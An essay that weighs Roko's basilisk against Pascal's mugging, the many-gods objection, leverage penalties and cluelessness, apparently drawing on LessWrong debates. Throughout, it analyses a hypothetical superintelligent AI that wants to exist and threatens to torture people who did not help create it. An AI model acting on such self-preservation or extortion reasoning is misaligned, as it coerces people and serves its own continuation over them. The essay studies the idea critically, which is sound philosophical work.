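If the difference really were that large, the rule for flood barriers could justify a considerable sacrifice here too. This would not require fanaticism, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold.

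Horosphere also argues that the comparison with Pascal's mugging is unfair. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and we have no reason to expect such a person to exist. But many people do expect humans to build a superintelligent AI, perhaps within a few decades. We can also guess something about its motives, because an AI with almost any aim has a reason to want to exist, and very few would have a reason to want not to.

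Another participant objected that we know far too little about superintelligent minds to predict what they would want. Horosphere replied that we can't predict a strong chess program's exact moves either, but we can expect it to give up a pawn more readily than a queen.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says that we can know nothing about such an AI. It supports the claim that an AI would prefer to exist, just as the rules of chess support the claim about queens, but it gives much less support to the claim that the AI would punish people. Losing a queen usually makes it harder for a chess program to win, whereas torturing people who failed to help could advance an AI's aims only if the disputed reasoning about past events is correct.

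The resources needed to punish people may matter less than they seem to. In the later post, Horosphere suggests that the AI could carry out its threat in only a small, randomly chosen share of possible worlds. If it punished people in one world in 1,000, it would use a thousandth of the resources overall, but each person's chance of being punished would also fall to a thousandth. To give people as strong a reason to help as before, the AI would have to make the punishment about a thousand times worse.

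Elsewhere the post argues that nothing would matter more to someone suffering a sufficiently painful torture than avoiding it, so the burden of proof should fall on people who say that the AI will not inflict it. A commenter replied that extreme suffering can outweigh everything else only if it is also likely enough. Horosphere answered that a proof would be ideal but that a very powerful counterargument would do. The case is stronger without the appeal to unlimited pain, because if the torture can be made as bad as the argument needs, its probability hardly matters, and the basilisk becomes much more like the mugging that Horosphere wants to distinguish it from.

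Horosphere concludes that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the basilisk would try to speed up progress in AI, but accepts that this would be bad in other ways. Those harms, including any risk to other people from a hastily built AI, should count against speeding it up.

Roko had started from a similar threat and concluded that nobody should build the AI. They differed partly because Roko was criticising a plan that its supporters could still change, while Horosphere doubted that one person could prevent the AI from being created. But if one person can do so little to stop the AI, one person's help may also add very little. Horosphere answered that an AI might care about even a tiny increase in its chance of existing, because it could go on to control so much of the universe. That could give the AI a motive, but the person deciding whether to help still needs to know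 how likely the AI is to act on that motive.

### Where the main replies disagree

Critics who think such a narrowly targeted punishment has almost no chance of happening mainly dispute step 5, that the AI would act on its supposed reason to punish. They also stress that every earlier step must be true. The reply that opposite punishments cancel out is an objection to step 6, that helping would make a person safer. People who would refuse all threats as a matter of policy dispute step 3, because the AI gains nothing by threatening people who would not help it anyway.

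## The reply that a punishment aimed at a particular kind of person has almost no chance

Many people who expect a superintelligent AI, and even fear it, think there is almost no chance that it will punish them for failing to help create it. They reason that such a punishment would require everything an ordinary AI disaster requires, and much more.

Suppose an AI wants to cover the Earth with solar panels and is indifferent to people. It could kill everyone without knowing who any of them are. To do so, it has to exist, be powerful enough, and overcome anyone who tries to stop it. The basilisk has to meet all these conditions and also care whether a particular person helped to create it. It has to find out what that person did, then reach them, or reconstruct them if they have died. It also has to prefer punishing them to everything else it could do with the same resources, such as encouraging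 people to help by rewarding those who do.

Adding a condition to a claim can never make the claim more probable, and a doubtful condition lowers its probability more than a likely one does. A parking fine also requires an authority that exists, cares who paid, can identify the car and sends the bill. Drivers know from experience that all of this is likely, so the extra conditions hardly reduce the chance of a fine, but nobody has similar experience of an AI that punishes people for what they did before it existed.

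### Five conditions and one in 10 billion

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant found even Horosphere's lowest figure for the probability difference, 1 in 1,000, very hard to justify and guessed 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. The reason was that five unlikely things would all have to be true:

1. Enough information about the person's brain survives for the AI to bring them back.
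2. The AI finds it worthwhile to simulate them.
3. It is angry enough about what they did to torture them, rather than use the simulation for something else.
4. It makes decisions partly out of anger, or has some other motive for hurting a person who can no longer affect anything.
5. No other powerful being has a better use for the resources and stops it.

The participant did not give each condition its own probability, but it is easy to see what the total would require.

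| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones hold | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 32 |
| 25% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

Someone who gives each condition a 25% chance ends up at about Horosphere's minimum, and someone who gives each a 1% chance ends up at the participant's guess. Their estimates differ by a factor of 25 on each condition and about 10 million on the overall chance.

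Horosphere also disputed the list itself. The AI might not need an exact record of anyone's brain, because a rough copy that could not tell it was a copy might be enough. The AI would not need to be angry if it punished people because it reasoned that it had to. And there might be no other powerful beings to interfere.

The first condition does not apply to anyone still alive when the AI arrives. If the other four each have a 10% probability, the chance for those people is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The fourth condition is harder to remove because another doubtful condition replaces it. An AI that does not act out of anger must accept the disputed argument that punishing people for past behaviour can serve its aims.

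### Mortimer Snodgrass and Orphan's Basilisk

A claim with so many conditions can still feel like a serious possibility once somebody has described it. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a town of a million people, with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it. The detective has no evidence that points to Mortimer rather than anyone else, so the chance that he did it is about one in a million, and investigating him is unfair.

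The harm grows when the police start looking for clues. Suppose a witness says that the killer had brown hair, as Mortimer does. If the police are considering only Mortimer and two people with other hair colours, they may think they have solved the case. But if half the town has brown hair, the chance that Mortimer did it has risen only to one in 500,000.

Yudkowsky calls this mistake privileging the hypothesis, which means singling out one possibility without evidence that favours it over its many rivals. He measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If a diamond is in one of a billion boxes, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes and only 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed before a possibility deserves individual attention.

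Another LessWrong user made up "Orphan's Basilisk" to show how this applies to Roko's Basilisk. In it, an entity called Steve hates everyone who has heard of Orphan's Basilisk. If Steve ever gains unlimited knowledge and power, he will torture them all forever, including anyone who has read this paragraph.

Nobody worries about Steve, although the punishment is as bad as any that Roko's basilisk could inflict. The user's explanation is that some people were already afraid of evil AI before they heard Roko's argument. The basilisk resembles something they fear, so they overestimate its probability. Steve resembles nothing in particular. (The user also imagined an Anti-Steve who rewards the same people, which is a different objection.)

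Horosphere's reasons for expecting a superintelligent AI that prefers to exist do set the basilisk apart from Steve. They rule out a great many of the boxes, but many remain, each containing an AI that behaves differently. Evidence that favours all of these AIs equally gives no reason to expect the one that tortures people who failed to help rather than any of the others.

Uncertainty about what a superintelligent AI would do should be spread over everything it might do, so it gives no special support to the idea that the AI would punish a particular kind of person. Yudkowsky describes the same mistake in arguments about evolution. Biologists disagree about some details of how species evolved, and a creationist concludes that a designer may have made them. But the biologists are unsure which evolutionary explanation is right, and that gives no special support to a designer.

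Another participant took this reasoning much further. They argued that if no information can pass between a person and an AI, each is only one of at least 10<sup>100</sup> minds that the other could imagine, so even a moment's thought about the other is wasted. Horosphere replied that these possibilities need not be equally likely, and that the AI would appear on the same planet as the people it threatened. The participant answered that such an AI would have ordinary causal links to those people, so the threat would not be acausal. That may be true, but calling the threat causal does not make it less likely. An AI that could read old web pages could find its critics much more easily than one in another universe could.

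Horosphere also suggested that fame might make the basilisk more likely than its rivals. Its fame could make it a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. A participant objected that being well known to "largely clueless humans" would have very little effect on which AI came to exist. Horosphere agreed, but thought it might affect what the AI chose to do. Fame could make the punishment more likely if the AI's decision depended on what people expected of it, but it would make no difference to an AI that had no aim of punishing people for the past.

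### Hanson's leverage penalty

Most people would ignore a one in 10 billion chance of punishment. A fanatic would not, because a bad enough punishment could make up for the low probability. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people a claim puts in your power, the lower its prior (the credence you give it before seeing evidence) should be. His aim was to keep large stakes from outweighing low probabilities without ignoring any probability or limiting any utility.

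Yudkowsky explains in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) why the usual way of setting priors is not enough. That method halves a hypothesis's probability for every bit of information needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives (1 followed by 100 zeros). One could reply that fully describing his magic and motives would take more than 332 bits, so the probability of that hypothesis is below one in a googol.

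The mugger could then offer to save a googolplex lives, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. The probability of his story would shrink enough to offset the larger number only if the story took more than a googol bits to describe, but he has changed only one word. The stakes can therefore grow far faster than the complexity of the story.

Hanson's suggestion relies on how few people can be in such a powerful position. If one person controls the fate of *N* people, someone picked at random from all of them has only about a 1 in *N* chance of being the person in control. A claim that you are that person should start with a probability of about 1/*N*. The expected number of lives at stake is then

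*N* × 1/*N* = 1,

whatever number the mugger chooses. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

Evidence can still make a difference despite the penalty. The last column of this table assumes that Pascal sees something 1,000 times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying.

| Lives the mugger claims to control | Prior | Expected lives at stake | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
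| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | About 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 | About 1,000 |
| A googol | 1 in a googol | 1 | About 1,000 |

The mugger now needs better evidence, not a bigger number. But even without evidence, paying five dollars to save one life in expectation would be a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim haggles and pays a penny for one five-hundredth as many lives.

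Yudkowsky would therefore apply both penalties. If the mugger's story also takes 20 bits to describe, the expected benefit falls from one life to about a millionth of a life. The mugger could name infinitely many numbers, and if each possibility added one expected life, the total would be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Penalising the more complicated possibilities should also keep this total finite.

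### A threat to one person

The leverage penalty works well against a mugger who offers to save a vast number of other people. It does much less against a threat to torture the person who is deciding, because the decision would affect only one person's fate, so *N* is 1 and there is no penalty. The same problem arises in Bostrom's version of the mugging, in which Pascal himself would receive the extra days of life.

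Readers of Yudkowsky's post noticed this gap. One imagined a madman who has an immortality drug and a very fast spaceship and threatens to leave his victim tied up on board for an inconceivable number of years. Another asked about someone who threatens a single person with inconceivably intense suffering.

One could try to extend the penalty by counting lifetimes of experience instead of people. Yudkowsky suggests that the reasoning could apply to any points in a network of causes, which may allow this. If what someone does in one ordinary lifetime determines what happens to them in *N* later ones, the lifetime in which they decide makes up very little of their total experience, so the penalty might then apply to the spaceship case.

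But a punishment can be terrifying without being that long. Ten thousand years of torture is as long as 125 lifetimes of 80 years, so the extended penalty would divide its probability by about 125. A 1% chance would become 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500, which is still above one in a million. If the AI made the torture more intense instead of longer, the penalty would not apply. Someone who thinks the basilisk's probability is far lower than this needs another reason, such as the list of conditions.

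### A hole in the sky

Yudkowsky's main objection to such extreme priors is that no evidence could ever overcome them. He imagines a victim who refuses to pay because the chance of controlling a googolplex lives is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky with blue fire, and people in the next street start screaming. The victim still refuses. Changing their mind would take about a googol bits of evidence, but human eyes send the brain only about a million bits a second. The victim would always find it more likely that their neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce a hallucination than that the mugger was telling the truth.

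Yudkowsky calls this person Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The Muggle is also a physicist. A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, but only if humanity survives. The Muggle therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

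The penalty causes no such trouble for stakes the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived could determine the fate of 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of future life. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10<sup>−68</sup>. About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that prior, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room on Earth. The penalty therefore doesn't justify dismissing every claim that people alive now could have a huge influence.

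The Muggle could also act sensibly without believing the mugger. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if not, the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. The Muggle should then hand over the five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky thought this was better than ignoring the evidence, but he also found it suspiciously clever.

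He preferred to question the prior. People cannot work out everything that follows from their beliefs, so a very low prior may be a mistake. If strong evidence appears for something they had given a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, they should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the original estimate was wrong, rather than just multiply the prior by the strength of the evidence.

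Only real evidence can justify this change of mind, so the mugger cannot ask Pascal to imagine a hole in the sky, get him to admit that he would be impressed, and then demand the money at once. Yudkowsky was not sure about the proposal and called the problem "wide-open". One reader objected that probabilities should describe the world, so nobody should lower them just because they lead to bad decisions. Hanson's point that few people can be in a powerful position is an independent reason for the penalty, but it does not cover a threat to one person.

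An estimate of one in 10 billion for the basilisk is much easier to revise than one in a googolplex. About 33 bits of evidence would be enough to make the threat as likely as not. Someone who correctly states the random ten-digit number in a sealed envelope provides about that much evidence that they know what is inside. A person can therefore give the basilisk a very low probability today and still revise it in response to what future AI systems do.

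### When long lists mislead

Listing conditions and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. On Silver's figures, Trump had a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

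Yudkowsky identifies three common mistakes in estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. People forget that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the total by more than it should, and a sceptic who wants a lower answer can always add more stages.

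His worst example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, saw only one main route to a successful revival, and had wanted cryonics to work. He accepted that it is hard to imagine properly how surprising success at the earlier steps would be, but he thought that breaking a prediction into steps was usually better than guessing the total. Businesses do this when they estimate how many people will complete every step of a purchase.

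The multiplication itself is correct if the numbers are right, so the term "fallacy" is a little misleading. The five conditions for the basilisk do invite some of these mistakes, though. Suppose someone gives each condition a 10% chance when considering it alone. If an AI has already gone to the trouble of simulating a dead person who refused to help it, punishment becomes a more plausible explanation. The last three conditions might then deserve 50% each, and the total would be

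0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125,

or 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 100,000.

This correction can go too far, because accounting for the connection between two conditions does not remove the doubt about either of them. If punishment is the most plausible reason for the AI to simulate that person, anyone who doubts that the AI would want to punish people should also doubt that it would simulate them. The probability of the second condition might then be much lower than 10%.

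The total also cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely condition. If there is a one in a billion chance that an AI would see any point in punishing people for the past, the whole story has at most a one in a billion chance, however closely the other conditions are connected. A critic who is confident that one condition is that unlikely does not need a long list of others. Horosphere would dispute the figure, and the two would be arguing again about what kind of decision theory an AI would follow.

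Long lists can also mislead in the other direction, by making a very unlikely event look quite probable. Horosphere describes several ways an AI might find its victims, such as searching the internet or simulating average human minds. If someone lists 20 ways for a thing to happen and gives each an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 33%. That total may be far too high if the person chose 2% because they were reluctant to say 0.01%.

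### People who have discussed the basilisk in public

Even a good estimate of the average person's chance of being punished may be too low for someone in the targeted group. Horosphere worried that thinking deeply about the basilisk had made them a likely target, whether or not they obeyed it. Another participant replied that somebody would first have to pick Horosphere out, but admitted that posting about it online made this easier.

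Suppose an AI punished 1,000 people. If it chose them at random from 8 billion, each person's chance would be 1 in 8 million. If it chose them from 10,000 people who had written about the basilisk in public, each writer's chance would be 1 in 10. Targeting would make each writer 800,000 times more likely to be chosen.

Both figures assume that the AI punishes people for this reason. If the chance of that is one in a billion, a public writer's chance of punishment is one in 10 billion. Horosphere feared partly that people who understand the argument well give the AI more reason to carry out its threat. That could also raise the one-in-a-billion chance, but only if the AI already accepts that it can gain something by punishing people for past behaviour.

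## The reply that opposite punishments cancel

Someone could give the basilisk a 1% chance of being real and still have no reason to obey it. If another being is just as likely to punish them for obeying, and just as severely, then obeying makes them no safer. This reply doesn't depend on either punishment being improbable, so it could succeed even if the many conditions required for the basilisk to exist don't make it unlikely.

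### From Diderot to the perverse master

Philosophers call this idea the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Pascal's table has one column for God's existence and one for God's non-existence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the second column covers many possibilities, because even if Pascal's God does not exist, a god with different demands might.

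James Cargile showed in 1966 how easy it is to invent rival gods. For each real number, he imagined a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1982 that salvation might lie with the Anabaptists, the Mormons, Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack, 2012) collects stranger examples, including a god who rewards only people who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines.

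The existence of many rival gods doesn't make it safe to follow none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that rival gods matter only if they also offer an infinite reward, which seems to rule out Kali and Odin, and only if their demands conflict with those of Pascal's God. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* considers two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. In that case the wager can't settle which religion to choose, but followers of either have some chance of salvation and non-believers have none. Jeff Jordan defends this version of the wager, as a reason to pick some religion and hope it is the right one.

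The objection therefore needs a god who favours people who don't wager. David Hume suggested that if a god took offence at human folly, only "the philosophical sceptics" would deserve his compassion. Leslie Stephen seems to have been the first to use such a god against Pascal, in 1898. Adding this god to the other two gives non-believers a chance of salvation as well.

| | A god who saves only Christians | A god who saves only Muslims | A god who saves only sceptics |
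|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | Saved | Not saved | Not saved |
| Muslim | Not saved | Saved | Not saved |
| Non-believer | Not saved | Not saved | Saved |

In 1983, Michael Martin described a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager on him and rewards people who don't. This is a problem for Pascal if the master counts any wager on God as a wager on himself.

### Rival muggers and rival AIs

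Pascal could use the same idea against his mugger. Hájek and Jackson note that the mugger, or any other stranger, might do him great harm if he hands over his wallet. They also report Hiller and Hansen's suggestion that every mugger has a symmetric counterpart, who would offer a similar reward for turning the first one down. If both are equally likely, Pascal can keep his wallet without ignoring small probabilities or limiting the value of a happy life.

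In the LessWrong discussion that Horosphere started, one participant imagined punishments opposite to the basilisk's. Two possible AIs might both want to exist and hate each other, and AI B would torture anyone who helped AI A. Or future humans might run vast numbers of simulations of our time and punish the people in them for helping basilisks.

Competition between AIs does not by itself remove the reason to help one of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first superintelligent AI will punish everyone who didn't help to create it, and that ten candidates are equally likely to be that AI. Someone who helps none of them has a 1% chance of punishment. Someone who helps one has a 0.9% chance, because they are safe if that candidate comes first. The reason to help is a tenth as strong as it would be with a single candidate. It disappears only if some of the AIs would treat their rivals'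 helpers worse than people who did nothing, as AI B would.

### Three in a million against two in a million

Suppose there is a 3 in a million chance that a being will punish people for refusing to help it, and a 2 in a million chance that a different being will punish them equally badly for helping. The probability difference is therefore 1 in a million, and the rule for flood barriers recommends helping only if

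(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × *L* > *c*,

which means that the punishment must be more than a million times worse than the cost of helping. The table keeps the first chance at 3 in a million and varies the second.

| Chance of punishment for helping | Probability difference | How bad the punishment must be to justify helping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in a million | Over 333,333 times the cost |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | Over 1 million times the cost |
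| 2.99 in a million | 1 in 100 million | Over 100 million times the cost |
| 3 in a million | None | Nothing would justify it |
| 4 in a million | −1 in a million | Nothing would justify it, since helping adds to the danger |

The second being can change the decision even if it is less likely than the first. If the punishment is 500,000 times as bad as the burden of helping, helping is worthwhile in the first row but not in the second. If the being that punishes helpers would inflict twice as much suffering, its 2 in a million chance would count as much as a 4 in a million chance of the original punishment, and helping would again add to the danger.

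### Why an exact balance would be a coincidence

Opponents of this reply can point out that the fourth row is a special case, because it requires the two beings to be exactly equally likely. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if two such different stories had the same one. If the probabilities differ even slightly, a severe enough punishment makes that difference matter.

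What Duncan calls the ambitious version of the objection holds that infinite rewards can cancel even when their chances differ. If any chance of salvation has infinite value, then a god who saves sceptics offsets a god who saves Christians, even if the first has a one in a trillion chance of existing and the second has a 50% chance. Duncan thinks this version fails because, as with the coin toss, a better chance of an infinite prize must be worth more than a worse one. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) shows how to keep the better chance more valuable without making the prize finite, by comparing outcomes through ratios instead of giving each one a utility.

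Duncan prefers to replace infinity with a very large number, *H*. Let *p*<sub>C</sub> be the probability of the god who saves Christians, *p*<sub>S</sub> the probability of the god who saves sceptics, and *f* the worldly advantage of not believing. Christian belief is then the better bet when

*p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>S</sub> > *f* ÷ *H*.

If *f* is 10 units and *H* is 10 trillion, any difference greater than one in a trillion is enough. Duncan gives the example of *p*<sub>C</sub> = 0.00002 and *p*<sub>S</sub> = 0.00001. Both gods are very improbable, but the difference between their probabilities is ten million times larger than it needs to be. A defender of the wager therefore needs only a small reason to think one god likelier than the other.

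Tradition might supply a reason to take some gods more seriously than others. Jordan argues that generations of thinkers have examined the major religions, but not the gods that philosophers have recently invented. He thinks people can ignore these invented gods, just as people who bet on a coin ignore the possibility that it will land on its edge.

William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. They argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simple because all the other traditional attributes of God follow from it. A god who cares about Chardonnay needs further explanation, which makes him less probable.

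Something similar may be true of AIs. Horosphere thought a simple basilisk was more likely than one that tortures people for obeying the simple basilisk. The first has an obvious motive, since it wants to exist, while explaining the second takes an extra step. Horosphere also doubted that every possible AI has an opposite. An AI might want to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, but an AI with the opposite aim would probably be more complicated, and there is no obvious reason for anyone to build it.

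In another LessWrong exchange, a user argued that we know too little about possible AIs to favour any of them. A commenter replied that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds. People build AIs to do useful work, and even an AI that destroyed the world to make paperclips would probably have started as a tool for making them. Most possible minds couldn't do anything useful, so the ones people might build are an unusual group. The commenter's point was general and not a defence of the basilisk, but it means that a critic can't just assume every AI has an equally likely opposite.

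### How much tradition and simplicity can do

James Franklin defends Pascal by saying he wrote for worldly Parisians of about 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that these readers also knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism, ancient and American paganism and alleged Satanism, and could easily have imagined more.

Jordan's appeal to tradition is also weaker than it looks. Pasternack, who wants to defend the wager, points out that earlier generations were just as clever as we are but knew much less. For centuries, respected thinkers believed that demons caused disease, so a belief's long survival is little evidence that it is true. And the basilisk dates from 2010, so no tradition supports it.

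Pasternack would rather exclude rival gods by looking at the structure of the bet. A god who saves everybody gives no reason to choose one act over another, so a gambler can ignore him. This agrees with the probability-difference rule. Pasternack also excludes a god who forbids wagering, arguing that nobody can sincerely wager on him. But such a god can affect the decision even if nobody bets on him, because the chance that he exists and punishes everyone who wagers lowers the value of wagering on Pascal's God.

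Bartha's later model, from 2012, has a similar weakness. It treats the wager as a series of decisions, and after each round a god's probability rises or falls according to how good a bet he was. Beliefs are acceptable only if they would stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose, to simplify, that one god rewards only his own followers, another rewards everyone except his own followers, and each has a 50% chance of existing. Following the first god brings a reward whichever of them exists, and following the second never does, so in the next round the first god gets all the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the model's result a kind of vindication of Pascal. But the fact that the second god was a bad bet is no evidence that he doesn't exist, so someone who thinks probabilities should follow the evidence will not want to change them for this reason.

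### Duncan's modest version

Duncan accepts that a god who saves sceptics has to be about as probable as a god who saves Christians. He argues that nobody can tell which is more likely.

Duncan first claims that any god who saves people according to their honest beliefs is unfair. A teacher doesn't owe her pupils Halloween sweets, but she does wrong if she gives them to everyone except the child with red hair. Since a perfect god would be fair, Duncan gives both gods a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%, so any difference between their probabilities must be tiny.

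The evidence on that difference is mixed. The New Testament favours the first god, though Duncan considers it very weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. Moral considerations favour the second god. Pascal offers his wager to people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and among them the non-believers are following the evidence. It would be strange for a perfect god to hide the evidence and then reward people for respecting the lack of it, but even stranger for him to reward them for believing anyway. Duncan thinks nobody can weigh these considerations precisely enough to find a difference of, say, 0.001 percentage points, so nobody can use the wager to decide whether to believe.

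One could object that an imperfect god might not care about fairness, which would remove the sceptics' advantage. Duncan replies that it would remove the Christians' advantage too, because Christian scripture describes a perfect god. This exchange is the part most relevant to the basilisk, because nobody expects a torturing AI to be fair and no scripture describes one. A person deciding whether to obey it therefore can't use fairness or scripture as evidence.

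Duncan acknowledges that readers who find the New Testament more convincing than he does will not accept his conclusion. Being unable to tell which of two probabilities is larger is also different from knowing that they are equal. A person who leans very slightly toward one god might think that is enough, given what is at stake.

### What would future extorters want?

The LessWrong participant who imagined AI B similarly argued that we have no idea what future AI extorters would want, so threatening us is pointless. Horosphere answered that an AI would at least want people to help bring it about. The participant asked which AI this meant, since making one AI more likely makes another less likely. It is also unclear which actions today would favour which AI.

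The participant then gave a reason to expect many AIs to be on our side. If people partly succeed in giving AIs human values, those AIs will resemble one another. If people fail, the AIs' values will be more or less random and will vary widely. AIs with roughly human values could therefore be the largest group, even if they are a minority. Horosphere suggested that the others might unite against them, since they would all gain from trading human suffering for a better chance of existing. The participant saw no reason why they would, because those AIs would probably differ from each other as much as from the ones that cared about people.

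By the end, Horosphere agreed that we don't know enough to be confident about what extorters would want, but denied that this made the probabilities cancel. Horosphere was right, because not knowing the difference between two probabilities doesn't make it zero. But Horosphere still needs the expected punishment for doing nothing to be greater than the expected punishment for helping. The motive to exist makes it greater only if AIs that would punish their rivals' helpers are less likely, or less cruel, than AIs that would punish people who did nothing.

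### When effects cancel in expectation

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) offers a way to decide when unknown possibilities cancel. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you, then slightly delays other people, and eventually affects which children some of them conceive. One of those children's descendants could be a murderous dictator. These distant effects will almost certainly matter more than whether the lady got across.

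The good and bad effects will not balance in reality. Someone who takes 10,000 steps, each equally likely to be forward or back, ends up on average about 80 steps from where they started, and that average grows with more steps. But before they set out, their expected position is their starting point. Similarly, for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves concludes that these effects cancel when we calculate expected values, so the benefit to the old lady can decide whether we should help her.

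This reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Many philosophers reject the principle because the probabilities can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, one could give "red" and "not red" a probability of ½ each, or list red alongside ten other colours and give it 1/11. Similarly, if we list ten kinds of AI that punish refusal and one kind that punishes help, giving all eleven equal probability makes punishment for refusal ten times as likely, but a different list could reverse this.

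Greaves thinks that a restricted version of the principle must still be right, since everyone uses something like it for a coin they know nothing about. It works best when each possibility has a precise counterpart. For example, the counterpart of Steve, the made-up being who tortures everyone who has heard of him, is Anti-Steve, who rewards the same people. The unknown effects of building a flood barrier cancel in the same way as those of helping the old lady, leaving the barrier's known effect of keeping the water out.

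### When the reasons on each side are different

Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of one act will be better than those of another, other reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the future size of the population, and this effect could matter more than the lives themselves. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. These arguments rely on different facts, so they are not mirror images, and it would be arbitrary to declare them equally strong.

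The dispute about the basilisk looks more like this than like Steve and Anti-Steve. An AI's wish to exist is a reason to expect punishment for refusing to help it. Helping might also be dangerous, but for a different kind of reason, which is the existence of competing AIs and of AIs that care about people. If so, critics can't assume that the two reasons cancel exactly, though whatever remains may not favour the believers.

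We can represent this state of mind with imprecise credences, which are sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. Suppose a person considers all four pairs of probabilities in this table reasonable and can't choose between them. Helping means losing 1 unit, and the last two columns show how much better or worse helping is than refusing.

| Punished for refusing | Punished for helping | If the punishment is 10 million units | If the punishment is 10 billion units |
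|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 1 in a million | +29 | +29,999 |
| 3 in a million | 2 in a million | +9 | +9,999 |
| 2 in a million | 3 in a million | −11 | −10,001 |
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | −31 | −30,001 |

Making the punishment a thousand times worse makes the good results better and the bad results worse, but it gives no new reason to help, because the person still doesn't know whether helping is safer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes large stakes will make up for a tiny difference in probability. If the punishment were only 100,000 units, refusing would be better in every row, because the person would lose more by helping than they could possibly gain.

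Greaves compares three rules for choosing in such cases. The most permissive allows an act unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities, so the person could either help or refuse. The strictest forbids an act if an alternative is better on even one set, which rules out both helping and refusing. On the third, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves thinks this third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. None of the rules requires either act.

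Hájek argued in 2000 that the wager itself fails for a person with imprecise credences if their range of probabilities for God's existence includes zero. Susanna Rinard has replied that a rational person's range should not include zero if God's existence is a contingent matter. That reply would not help the basilisk argument, because every probability in the table is already above zero. The problem there is not knowing which of the two opposite punishments is more likely.

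### Is there always a best guess?

Greaves admits that a simpler view may be correct. Perhaps a rational person just has to settle on some probabilities and act on them. People often have conflicting reasons when they choose a job or a degree course, and most decide without feeling paralysed.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, develops an alternative of this kind. On this view, a person in such a situation has a precise but fragile credence, which more evidence or thought could easily change. If their best guess today is 3 in a million for punishment for refusing and 2 in a million for punishment for helping, they should use those numbers. With a punishment of 10 million units, helping is then better by 9 units, so the large stakes affect the decision again. Cluelessness therefore undermines the case for obeying only if the person has no best guess, or if that guess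 is close enough to an even balance.

Doubts about the direction of an effect can matter even when the stakes are astronomical, as in arguments for preventing human extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines what follows if we don't know whether the long-term future would be good or bad overall. It finds that, under a strong form of this ignorance, some global health charities do more good for the money than efforts to reduce the risk of extinction.

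### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026) takes the problem further in a post also called *Cluelessness*. To do the most good for everyone, people would have to compare all the consequences of their acts, including many that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni argues that we understand these consequences too roughly to justify preferring any act to another on the grounds that it does more good.

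A natural reply is that the consequences we are unaware of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel. DiGiovanni disagrees because discovering a new consequence should affect what people expect of the ones they haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry. A commenter answered that people would then have information about the direction of their errors and should correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

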